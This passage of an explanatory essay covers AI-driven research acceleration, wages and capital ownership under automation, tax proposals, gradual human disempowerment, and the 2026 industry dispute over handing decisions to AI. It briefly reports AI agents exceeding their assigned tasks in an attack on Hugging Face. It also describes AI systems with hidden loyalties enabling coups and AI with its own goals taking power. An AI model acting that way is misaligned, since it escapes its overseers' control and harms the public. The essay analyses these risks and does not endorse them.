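Anthropic added people and chips throughout the period, so a doubled pace doesn't mean that r is above 1 or that the loop sustains itself. A self-sustaining loop would have to speed up without those additions. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes self-improvement with a number like the one epidemiologists use for infections. If it is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation of AI. According to the paper, progress can be fast while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone sees an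 acceleration.

METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, computing and data that would prevent further progress within 12 months, and didn't find significant ones. It isn't confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more details. Lambert, who wrote before the assessment, expected friction to keep progress roughly linear. METR's finding is some evidence against this, but he also predicted that 2026 would feel like a huge step, and his view could still be right if the doubling turned out to be a one-time increase.

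Others read the report as a sign that *AI 2027* was more accurate than its grading suggested. The blog thezvi puts the speed-up several months ahead of the scenario. The comparison is rough, because the scenario's multiplier covers only better algorithms, while METR's figure covers benchmark gains from every source. A multiplier of 2 is also far below 50. In the scenario, most of the increase from 2 to 50 comes from AI taking over research judgment, which the independent tests suggest it has not yet done.

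Even a self-sustaining loop might improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that are enough to sustain the loop, such as making training code more efficient, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. They think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term and would be strongest in software, mathematics and other fields where a computer can check the answer. A narrow system might still discover something that helps it everywhere else, such as a way for models to learn from very few examples.

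### From AI research to other sciences

The largest forecasts assume that the acceleration would spread to other fields. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted a "compressed 21st century" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He thinks that once powerful AI exists, biology and medicine could make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

Amodei doesn't expect progress to be instantaneous, and he lists five things that limit what intelligence can do:

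- The outside world has its own speed. Cells divide and animals grow at a fixed rate.
- Some questions need data that nobody has collected.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very intelligent mind can't predict them.
- Laws, habits and people's reluctance to change get in the way.
- Nothing can break the laws of physics.

He argues that, over time, intelligence makes it possible to get around most of these limits, for instance by designing experiments that need fewer steps, and that only the laws of physics are absolute.

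MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, reach a similar figure, a century of technological progress in a decade, by estimating how fast research effort could grow. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. At 4%, it would take a century to grow fiftyfold. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the effective computing available for AI grows about tenfold a year. If AI research effort matched the human total and then grew at that rate, it would be fifty times as large in under two years. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a great acceleration is likely even if r is below 1, since chips and investment would supply much of the growth.

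The argument that AI would speed up progress is weakest where it assumes that more research effort brings more progress. In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor observe that the number of scientific papers has grown exponentially for more than a century, while progress by most measures has not. They compare adding AI to this system with adding lanes to a motorway when the delay is at a tollbooth. In their view, the delay in science comes from the time scientists need to absorb new work, test it and give up old theories, and a flood of AI-written papers could make it longer. AI can also spread mistakes. Their earlier research found that a common error in the use of machine learning, letting test data leak into training, affected about 300 papers in 17 fields.

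Their argument is strongest if people still have to read the papers. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume AI that can also do the reading and testing, so more evidence about today's publishing won't resolve the disagreement. The 2026 results in mathematics don't resolve it either, because a computer can check a formal proof without waiting for anything in the outside world.

Medicine is the harder case. Suppose a new drug needs four years in the laboratory and six in clinical trials. Making the laboratory work ten times as fast cuts the total from 10 years to 6.4, far short of the tenfold speed-up needed to fit a century of progress into a decade. To reach one year, the trials would also have to shrink to about seven months. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients and a long time to detect an effect. Much better drugs, he argues,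 could be tested faster. That may hold for a drug that clears an infection in days, but to shorten the trial of a drug meant to prevent dementia over twenty years, researchers would need an early sign in the body that reliably predicted who would later fall ill. They would have to follow some patients for a long time to show that it did.

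## Wages and ownership if machines can do most work

Faster research and growth could make the world much richer, but most people get their income from wages. In developed countries, owners of capital have historically received between 20% and 40% of national income, according to the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. Workers have received the rest, which is called the labour share. Machines that could do most work might change both wages and the share of the world's income that goes to people who have only their labour to sell.

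### Why past automation raised wages

Ruan summarises research by Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo that separates three effects of automation. A mechanical digger displaces workers who use shovels, but it also makes buildings cheaper, so builders put up more of them and need more electricians. Over time, automation also creates new jobs, such as repairing diggers.

The second and third effects have mostly outweighed the first because people and machines have been complements. As Trammell and Patel put it, hands become more valuable when hammers are plentiful. But the gains were uneven. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that industrial robots badly disrupted some local labour markets, and they attribute a significant share of American wage inequality to the displacement of workers from tasks.

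All this depends on there being tasks that machines can't do. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) points out that new jobs usually combine old abilities. Writing instructions for AI became a job only recently, but it consists of deciding what you want, drafting a request, reading the answer and judging it. If machines could do each of these steps, they could do the job from the day it appeared.

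### A race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and let machines take over harder and harder ones. With the elasticity of substitution they use in their simulations, 0.5, output is

Y = A / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L),

where Φ is the share of tasks machines can do, K is capital, L is labour and A is general productivity. The wage is the output that a little more labour would add. Once Φ passes K/(K + L), the formula no longer applies. Machines can then do so many tasks that people have to compete with them for some of the same work, and the wage drops to what a unit of capital earns.

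The table uses Korinek and Suh's starting values, which give workers 66% of income, and sets the initial wage at 100.

| Tasks machines can do | Wage if capital doesn't grow | Capital needed to keep the wage at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 61% (start) | 100 | The initial amount |
| 70% | 83 | 1.2 times as much |
| 80% | 44 | 1.8 times |
| 90% | 36 | 3.5 times |
| 100% | 36 | No amount is enough |

Automation lowers wages by crowding people into fewer tasks, while investment raises them by making those tasks more valuable. In Korinek and Suh's "business as usual" simulation, the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1% a year. Investment keeps up with automation, so wages rise indefinitely along with output, which grows about 2% a year.

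In the baseline AGI scenario, machines can do everything within 20 years. Wages rise slightly at first, then collapse before automation is complete. In the aggressive version, which takes five years, wages collapse after about three. Output eventually grows by 18% a year in both, while wages stay flat. In a fourth scenario, automation advances in a burst, then slows because the remaining tasks are harder. Wages collapse in this scenario too, but start to recover around year nine, when the economy has built enough machines to make labor relatively scarce again. Wages can therefore fall steeply even without full automation, a point that *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) also makes.

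The dates come from Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 guess that AGI was 5 to 20 years away, so they are not evidence about timing. The wage results also depend on what else is scarce. If 10% of income goes to minerals or other fixed resources, wages peak after about ten years, even when automation is as slow as in the business-as-usual scenario. If machines also speed up research, wages do better, because rising productivity raises the pay of labour along with everything else.

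### What it costs to replace a worker

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks where wages would end up with AGI, which he defines as knowing how to do any valuable work, including physical work, with a finite amount of computing. An employer would then never pay a person more than the cost of the computing that could replace them.

Suppose an accountant earns $50 an hour, AI needs 20 hours of chip time to do an hour of her work, and chip time rents for $4 an hour. Replacing her would cost $80 an hour, so her wage is safe. If better software cuts the chip time to 5 hours, her employer can get the same work for $20, so she can't earn more than $20 an hour at it, however good she is. She can switch to the job within her abilities that takes AI the most chip time, but the cost of that chip time limits her pay there too.

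The limit on wages doesn't have to fall to zero. Restrepo assumes that software eventually stops improving and that chip time keeps its price because chips have other valuable uses. If chip rents rose from $4 to $6, the accountant's maximum wage would rise from $20 to $30.

Wages can hold steady while labour's share of income shrinks toward zero. An accountant who earns $20 an hour for 2,000 hours makes $40,000 a year. If everyone earns the same and the economy produces $100,000 per worker, the labour share is 40%. If more chips then raise output to $1 million per worker, the same wage is 4% of income, and after another tenfold increase it is 0.4%. If output grows 30% a year, each tenfold increase takes about nine years.

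For many tasks, the limit may not matter for a long time. In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) cite computer vision research which found that employing people would still make financial sense for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. General-purpose models that many firms share could shorten that delay.

### Whether workers would be better off than before

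Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If competitive markets had already put everyone to the best use, total output couldn't rise if a few workers moved to a zone without AI and went back to producing what they used to. So those workers must add at least as much in the AI economy as they could in the zone.

The proof assumes that human skill and computing are the only scarce inputs. If people in the zone also needed land and energy, they would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo accepts this but expects AI to help expand the supply of both.

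Thompson and colleagues also object that the proof compares full automation with none, whereas today's workers already benefit from automation. In Korinek and Suh's formula, the wage, in the model's units, is 0.5 when machines can do nothing, 1.4 at today's level of automation, and 0.5 again when machines can do everything. Full automation could therefore leave workers no worse off than they would be without machines, but still cut their current pay by almost two thirds.

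Averages would also hide large differences. If a shortage of computing power holds automation back, Restrepo expects total wages to rise throughout the transition, with temporary falls for particular skills. If automation is limited by what AI knows how to do, wages in an occupation can drop suddenly when AI learns its last task, while people whose tasks AI still can't do earn a large premium. On the empiricrafting podcast, one host put the chance that real wages will be higher a century after AGI at 71%, compared with 70% before discussing Restrepo's paper. The other host gave no figure because he thought the answer depended on the transition.

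### Work that people might keep

People may keep some jobs because customers want a person to do them. Restrepo doubts that this protects much work. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best in the world, knew the patient perfectly and never got tired. Thompson and colleagues give sport as a counterexample, since spectators pay to see human struggle and no amount of computing can replace an athlete. Korinek and Suh add jobs that society might reserve for people, such as priest and judge, and find that enough of these could keep wages growing even if machines could do everything.

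Average pay could rise even if only a small share of spending went to human work. If the labour share fell from 60% to 10% while output per worker rose tenfold, average pay would still rise by two thirds. But people would have to keep spending that tenth of their growing incomes on human work, and the work would have to be widely spread. Spending on sport could enrich very few people, because one athlete can entertain millions. Care is a better source of mass employment because each carer can look after only a handful of patients, but only if patients continue to prefer human carers.

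Comparative advantage, the principle David Ricardo used to explain trade, is another reason to think people could still have useful work even if AI is better at everything. They can do the work where its lead is smallest. Suppose an hour of chip time produces 20 legal summaries or 4 lessons, while a person can produce one of either in an hour. By giving a lesson, the person frees a quarter of an hour of chip time, enough for 5 summaries, so both sides can gain from the trade. But if chip time costs $4 an hour, AI can provide the same lesson for $1, so the person can't expect to earn more than that for an hour's work.

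Comparative advantage makes it likely that people will have something useful to do, but it doesn't guarantee a wage they can live on. They will earn one only if computing stays expensive relative to food and housing, and if employers find that a person's work is worth more than the cost of managing them and correcting their mistakes.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of directing AI and checking what it does, much as factory workers moved from lifting things to operating machines. Checking could pay very well if it remains essential and machines can't do it. Growiec and colleagues expect wages to rise for people whose work is essential and hard to automate, while people whose jobs machines can do entirely would earn only what the machines cost.

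The number of such jobs is less certain. If checking takes three minutes for every hour of work that AI has taken over, output must grow twentyfold to keep everyone busy. Machines may also take over the checking. The software company that doubled its output has already handed some of its code review to them. A law could require a human signature, but if almost anyone were qualified to sign, competition would keep the pay low. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is most plausible for work where mistakes are costly, AI's judgment is unreliable and good supervisors are hard to find.

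### Who would own the machines

Income that no longer went to workers would go to the owners of chips, robots and companies. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think this was not true in the past, because building more machines lowered the return on each one and raised wages, but that it will become true if machines can run without workers.

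The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. The highest income figure recorded in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

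Americans don't all own the same mix of assets, however. The poorer half hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house contributes nothing to making chips or robots. About 42% of Americans own no shares. Private companies, which small investors mostly can't buy into, have grown from 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 to 19%. Small differences in returns would also add up. After fifty years, a fortune growing at 20% a year would be about eight times as large as one that started at the same size and grew at 15%.

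Poor countries could be hit especially hard. They have been catching up by importing machines and methods that make their workers more productive, and Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or stop once labour is no longer scarce.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) agrees that capital's share of income may rise, but he considers a labour share near zero an extreme case. For capital to grow without limit, the next machine must always earn enough to cover its loss of value and still make investing more attractive than consuming. Rapid progress makes that harder because it makes last year's chips obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3%, each new machine has to return 33% a year, however many already exist. Otherwise accumulation stops, perhaps with capital taking 70% or 80% of income.

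Albrecht is right that even if machines can easily replace labour, labour won't necessarily earn nothing. But even his milder outcome would be a huge change. If capital took 80% of income and ownership stayed as concentrated as it is now, most people would be living on the remaining 20%.

### Taxing capital or sharing it

Trammell and Patel conclude that a steep, progressive and worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to contain inequality. Albrecht replies that workers would end up paying for it. If savers insist on a 4% return after tax, a 50% tax means an investment has to earn 8% before tax. Investors won't fund anything that earns less, so people have fewer machines to work with and their wages fall. An agreement between all countries would stop owners from moving their money abroad, but not from spending it instead of investing it.

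His objection is strongest while people and machines still work together. After full automation, investment no longer supports wages in this way, and the drawback of the tax is slower growth. With Korinek and Suh's values, taxing a quarter of capital income after depreciation would cut long-run growth from 18% to 13% a year. Someone who owned nothing would probably accept that in exchange for a share of the proceeds. Trammell and Patel admit that the tax would slow growth more than capital taxes do today, but still think it is worthwhile.

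Enforcement would be harder in a fast-growing economy. Trammell and Patel consider an investor with equal amounts in two countries who puts all new investment in one after the other raises its tax. They calculate that the low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital after about a decade at a 5% return, but in less than a year at 100%.

Growiec and colleagues' September 2026 survey compares such taxes with other proposals. Its main alternative is universal basic capital, which would give everyone a stake in the companies that profit from AI. Holders couldn't sell their stakes, because if they could, ownership would soon become concentrated again. The survey also covers a plan by several *AI 2027* authors to auction a limited number of permits for building robots and chips, and research by Korinek and Lockwood on taxing consumption.

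| Proposal | What it would have to achieve | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Capital tax that funds a basic income | Collect from mobile owners every year and raise payments as capital income grows | Owners move, invest less or lobby for smaller payments |
| Universal basic capital | Acquire broad stakes in the right companies before most of the gains arrive | The most profitable companies may be private or foreign |
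| Permits for robots and chips | Limit and monitor production in every major country | One country refuses to take part |
| Consumption tax | Replace lost taxes on wages without discouraging investment | AI systems use resources for purposes other than human consumption |
| Tax on the use of AI models | Capture AI companies' profits during the transition | Income shifts from software to the hardware it runs on |

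Growiec and colleagues favour the first two because they expect hardware to become the scarce input and to earn nearly all income. They think shared ownership would last better than a tax, since the payments grow automatically with the capital stock and owners have less reason to move abroad. But a government has to get the shares first. Investors will treat taking them from companies every year much like a tax, while buying them requires money early on, when nobody knows which companies will succeed.

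Land is easier to tax, because nobody can move it or reduce its supply. But natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income, so even taxing away all of that income would do little to limit inequality.

Any of these schemes may be hardest to fund before the economy has grown much richer. In a country that produces $80,000 per person, a 60% labour share comes to $48,000. If output grows by only 20% while the labour share falls to 30%, labour income drops to $28,800 per person, and making up the difference would take about 29% of all capital income. If output later reached ten times its original level and labour earned nothing, 6% of capital income would be enough to pay everyone $48,000.

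## How people could gradually lose influence over economy, culture and state

A government could tax machines to replace people's lost wages, but those people would then depend on the government to keep paying. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that dependence of this kind could spread through the economy, culture and the state until people had little influence over any of them. This could happen without an AI revolt or a sudden jump in ability, even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

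### Why institutions serve people

The argument starts from the claim that large institutions serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees that they will. People influence institutions through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and boycotting, but also because institutions need them to function. A company needs staff and customers, and an army needs recruits, so the people in charge have to keep enough of the population healthy, skilled and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that being needed matters more than deliberate action, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

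AI could weaken people's influence by taking over their roles. A strike achieves little if machines can do the strikers' work, and a government that doesn't need educated workers has less reason to pay for schools. AI would also make institutions better at whatever is already profitable, including things that harm people, such as designing addictive apps.

Competition then rewards whoever replaces people first. Suppose half of an economy belongs to companies that keep people in charge of every important decision and grow by 3% a year, while the other half belongs to companies that don't and grow by 10%. After 20 years the companies with people in charge make up 21% of the economy, and after 40 years only 7%, even if no company changes its approach. These growth rates are invented, and the result depends on human oversight slowing growth. That assumption applies more to future AI than to today's,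 because agents as unreliable as those Rabanser and colleagues tested could easily cost a company more than it saved by leaving them unsupervised.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people live well but have less and less influence. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food, energy or basic freedoms, and the outcome could include extinction. The paper quotes a very high personal estimate from the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 put the chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AGI and dies out as a result at 50%.

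### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. People therefore direct most of what the economy makes through what they buy, and also do most of the work of producing it. Falling wages would reduce what workers can buy, but people could also lose influence over decisions they now make as managers and shoppers. Companies already use software to help choose whom to hire, and shoppers rely on recommendations. AI could take over more of these choices, as well as decisions about where to invest and which suppliers to use.

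People may give up some of their influence over the economy before AI can do their work. If students expect AI to do a job in ten years, fewer will train for it, and employers will then need AI because they can't find people. The fall in junior hiring, whatever caused it, could have a similar effect, since a company that trains no beginners will eventually have few experts left to check its AI systems.

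People could lose influence over the economy even while official growth figures looked excellent. If output grew twentyfold while consumer spending fell from 70% to 7% of it, people would consume twice as much as before, but the other 93% of output would go to something else, such as building data centres to run more AI.

Every company today has human owners or answers to some human institution, so even spending on data centres that looks pointless to the public serves somebody's plan. Influence would pass to AI systems only if owners stopped making real decisions or the law let those systems own property. Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting AI ownership of assets for this reason.

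### Culture

Ideas have always needed people to spread them. This favoured useful ideas, such as recipes and ways of settling quarrels. It also limited the damage from harmful ones, because a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove this limit by creating, choosing and passing on ideas without people.

Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023, is an early and mostly harmless example of culture that spread partly because machines reproduced it easily. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and developers included this text in the data they used to train later models. A few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models behave like Sydney.

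AI could also speed up cultural change. People took years to learn to distrust spam and to recognise social media addiction, and they may have less time to learn about persuasive bots or artificial partners. Their preferences may not protect them, since people in the experiments described earlier preferred chatbots that flattered them.

Human culture might flourish and still lose its influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but remain marginal in the states they live in. But there is little evidence that AI is already displacing human culture. AI can produce large amounts of work that nobody looks at, as the many barely used new apps show.

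### The state

Even dictators need people to collect taxes, staff offices and carry weapons. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and the population can rebel. Kulveit and colleagues, following the historian Charles Tilly, argue that this dependence pushed rulers to share power. They add that autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan invested in education, which helped bring about democracy two generations later.

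AI could replace tax clerks and eventually soldiers, while better surveillance would let police stop protests before they began. Judges and legislators might stay in office but rely on AI to draft laws and explain them. If laws became too complex for anyone to understand without AI, citizens would find it hard to object to them. Governments would have reasons to accept these changes, including cheaper administration, less corruption and the fear that a rival state would make them first.

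### A state that lives on AI firms

Taxes are the clearest example of how people's loss of economic influence could lead to a loss of political influence. In fiscal year 2024, the US federal government got about 49% of its revenue from individual income taxes, about 35% from payroll taxes, which fall on wages, and about 11% from corporate income taxes, according to the Congressional Budget Office. Individual income taxes also fall on dividends and business profits, so the share of revenue that comes from work is between 35% and 84%, probably in the upper half of that range.

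In a hypothetical country, the government gets two thirds of its revenue from taxes on wages. AI then doubles the country's output and halves its wages. The government keeps public services as they were and pays citizens enough to make up for everything they have lost. The example leaves out taxes on spending.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Wages | 600 | 300 |
| Income from capital | 400 | 1,700 |
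| Tax on wages, at 25% | 150 | 75 |
| Tax on capital income, at 19% before and 22% after | 75 | 375 |
| Payments to citizens | 0 | 225 |
| Wages after tax plus payments | 450 | 450 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 67% | 17% |

Nobody is poorer, and the tax on capital has hardly risen, but half of what citizens live on now comes from the government. A 10% fall in wages would now cost the treasury 1.7% of its revenue, compared with 6.7% before the change, so the government has less reason to keep people productive. If five AI firms each earn 200 of the capital income, losing one would cost the treasury about 44, well over half of what all workers together pay in tax. A finance minister would probably put that firm's concerns ahead of workers'.

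Using the state to repair the economy makes people more dependent on the state just as it becomes less dependent on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. People's loss of influence can spread in other ways too. AI firms could spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, and so weaken the rules that limit them. If a government took control of AI-made media to protect citizens from manipulation, it would gain power over what they knew when they voted.

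### The comparison with oil states

Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a government that lives on income such as oil money instead of taxing its people. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply this idea to AI in their 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that once AI does the work, governments and companies will lose their reason to invest in people, much as rulers with oil wells can neglect schools and still pay their supporters.

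The comparison with oil states fails in several ways, some of which make the prospect look worse. An oil state still needs human soldiers and officials, whereas AI might replace them as well. AI firms are mostly private and can shift their profits abroad, while an oil field can't move and often belongs to the government. A state that relied on AI firms might lose its independence to them rather than gain independence from its citizens. These firms also need customers, many of whom are ordinary people for now, while an oil state can sell to foreigners.

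Oil doesn't determine a country's politics. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one while still taxing its citizens heavily. Researchers disagree about whether oil generally weakens democracy. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed individual countries over many decades, concluded in 2011 that dependence on oil had not made them more authoritarian. Norway's example suggests that countries should settle who controls AI income before it becomes large.

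### Lost to machines or captured by a few

Advanced AI could lead to two outcomes that call for different remedies. In one, a few people control the AI systems and everyone else loses influence. In the other, even owners and ministers only approve what AI systems recommend, because anyone who stopped to think would fall behind.

Dean Ball, who heads OpenAI's strategic futures team, is mainly concerned about a few people capturing power. In *These Parchment Barriers*, which he presents as his own view and not OpenAI's, he argues that political power has always rested on the cooperation of many people, as soldiers, officials and taxpayers. If a state can draw its revenue from data centres and its force from autonomous weapons, rulers no longer need to bargain with the public, and people could lose their power even while they continue to vote.

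People could also lose influence quickly. The 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group might use AI to seize power in a democracy. Plotters have always needed many helpers, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plot. With AI, they might need only systems that obey one leader, or systems trained to have a hidden loyalty.

One difference between capture by a few people and loss of control to AI is whether anyone could still reverse course. A dictator with an obedient AI army could choose to give power back, but a board of directors that no longer understood its own company could not retake control without ruining it. Capture can also turn into loss of control if the few people in charge come to rely on AI for every judgment.

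The remedies can conflict, because spreading AI widely among companies and countries makes it harder for one of them to dominate but also increases the competition that drives people to delegate to it. Ball wants a balance of power in which no small group can dominate the rest. He also warns that decentralisation won't solve everything, citing the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents went beyond their assigned tasks.

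### Whether votes and property would protect people

Critics can point out that people would keep their votes and their property even if nobody needed their work. Most pensioners, for example, have stopped working, yet they have great influence in rich democracies because they vote. Voters who control the government also control its taxes and its army, and shareholders can dismiss a board.

But pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, and many of those workers are the pensioners' children or expect to become pensioners themselves. Nobody knows how long voting rights would last in a country where hardly anyone was needed. Property may also protect people less than it seems to. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who were rich when the Industrial Revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs because the new wealth grew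 much faster than theirs. People who own no shares would not have even this limited protection.

Another criticism is that ordinary people may already have little political influence. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion with government policy on 1,779 questions in the United States from 1981 to 2002. They reported in 2014 that average citizens had little influence of their own once the preferences of rich people and interest groups were taken into account. Other researchers replied that rich and middle-income Americans agree on most questions, so the majority often gets its way. If Gilens and Page are right, people have less influence to lose than the theory assumes, being needed as workers has protected them less, and they would be in a weaker position to resist losing more.

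### Whether AI advisers could help citizens

AI could give citizens more power. A tenant with a good AI lawyer might stand up to a large landlord, and a voter could ask an AI what a 900-page bill would do to her pension. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests and keep up with machine decisions.

This works only if the adviser is loyal to its user, which the user would find hard to check. Landlords would have AI lawyers too, perhaps with far more computing power. Even loyal AI leaves the pressure to replace people in place. A system that faithfully serves a company will help it cut staff if asked, which is why Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning each system with its designers' intentions isn't enough. Advisers would help most in disputes that depend on knowledge and skill, and could do much less for someone whose only bargaining power was the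 threat to stop work.

### Whether societies would notice and stop

Most of these changes would be visible to the public, and the more slowly AI spreads, the more time people would have to respond. If it takes decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, voters would have many chances to object at elections. Some politicians have already started to object. In November 2026 Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, said that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity and not to robots.

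Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would stop the loss of their influence just because they noticed it. In relative disempowerment, people lose influence while services improve and incomes rise, so there may be no obvious moment to object. Rules that keep people involved also cost money, and the more they cost, the harder companies will try to get round them. If only one country accepted that cost, it might preserve its citizens' influence but become less powerful in the world. They therefore regard most limits on AI's role as stopgaps, and say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

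History gives some grounds for more optimism. Industrial countries banned child labour and shortened the working day although child labour and long hours were profitable, and competition didn't ruin them. Yet those reforms also made the countries stronger, because they produced healthier and better-educated workers. Successful reforms that protected people but made the country weaker would be better evidence for optimism, and they are harder to find.

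### Measuring a loss of influence

The theory would be easier to judge if anyone could measure influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend unsupervised. For culture, they would track how much of the widely read or watched material is still created by people. For politics, they would measure how complex laws have become, as a rough sign of whether people can understand them.

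The theory is about people's influence, but the existing figures that come close to measuring it only measure their participation. These include the falling share of code changes that people review at the software company described earlier, and the rising share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads. A manager who stops reading code and sets the company's goals instead participates less in the coding but may have gained influence. Kulveit and colleagues list how to tell helpful assistance from harmful displacement as an open research question.

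Subramanyam Sahoo's 2026 paper, *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance, Circa 2049*, models part of this process. In the model, institutions delegate more to AI because people look inefficient beside it. People then lose their skills through lack of practice, which makes them look even less efficient and leaves them less able to resist. It would be useful to test whether officials who delegate a task to AI can still do it, or competently overrule the AI, a few years later.

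### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In autumn 2026, AI companies began to argue publicly about whether they intended to hand power to their machines. In an October lecture at Harvard, OpenAI executive Dean Ball urged his audience to reject what he called the industry's "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force in society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people share this belief because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. In *The Silent Consensus*, the essay he based on the lecture, he imagines a company whose AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts and invest its money. If people only slow the company down, its owners have a strong incentive to "take their hands off the wheel". Kulveit and colleagues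 describe the same mechanism.

Mills reported that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI, citing unnamed sources (*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Axios, 25 November 2026). She also cited an old company slide that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and several remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he said of life-critical and safety-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

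Executives at rival companies disagreed. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Amodei replied the same day in a long post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* prints in full. He called it a terrible idea to turn governance over to AI. He wrote that supporters of autocracy have always claimed it makes better decisions, and that even if they were right, nobody should give up self-determination for efficiency. He said he had mixed views on automating particular tasks, such as driving or designing a drug. He thought it could save many lives, but he would consider limits on AI that builds its own successors and on uses that put people out of work too quickly. He accused some rivals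 of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed about the slogans.

Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) reprinted a follow-up in which Axios's sources, despite Amodei's denial, still described the belief that AI will take over human decisions as common among Anthropic's employees. Both accounts could be true, since employees can expect or even welcome something their chief executive opposes. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post didn't address his earlier remarks. He did defend one of them, that democracies might someday need fully autonomous weapons, by pointing out that Anthropic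 had refused to let anyone use its current models for such weapons.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found that the post matched Amodei's public record. But his *Being Against Handoverism* also argues that the companies have no workable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligent AI, and that every alternative to a handover he knows of is at least as bad, except not building it. He quotes an OpenAI employee, who posts as "roon" and thinks a handover is easy to oppose in principle, but that the organisations that gave themselves over to machines have been the ones that succeeded for decades.

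Amodei clearly wants a line between governing and doing tasks, but Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, observes that the industry finds the two increasingly hard to separate. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, no one has to decide to hand over government. Officials could delegate one task after another, each for a good reason, until the decisions left to them no longer mattered much. To defend the line, Amodei would need to say which tasks people must keep even when AI does them better, and who would enforce that against competitors. In his post, he leaves these choices to a mixture of society, governments, companies and consumers.

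*Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that a truly democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such AI at all, a decision the companies have already made for everyone else. It quotes a September interview in which Amodei was asked whether he would hand the technology over to the government. He worried that a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company. He was more open to some kind of joint oversight by several elected governments, which he said would take years to arrange.

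## Whether more intelligent machines would gain power over people

The executives who argued about a handover disagreed over what people should choose to give up, but an older worry is that people might not get the choice. Gradual disempowerment could happen with AI that does what its owners ask, but an AI system with its own goals might take power from people if it were better than they are at achieving those goals.

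### The gorilla problem

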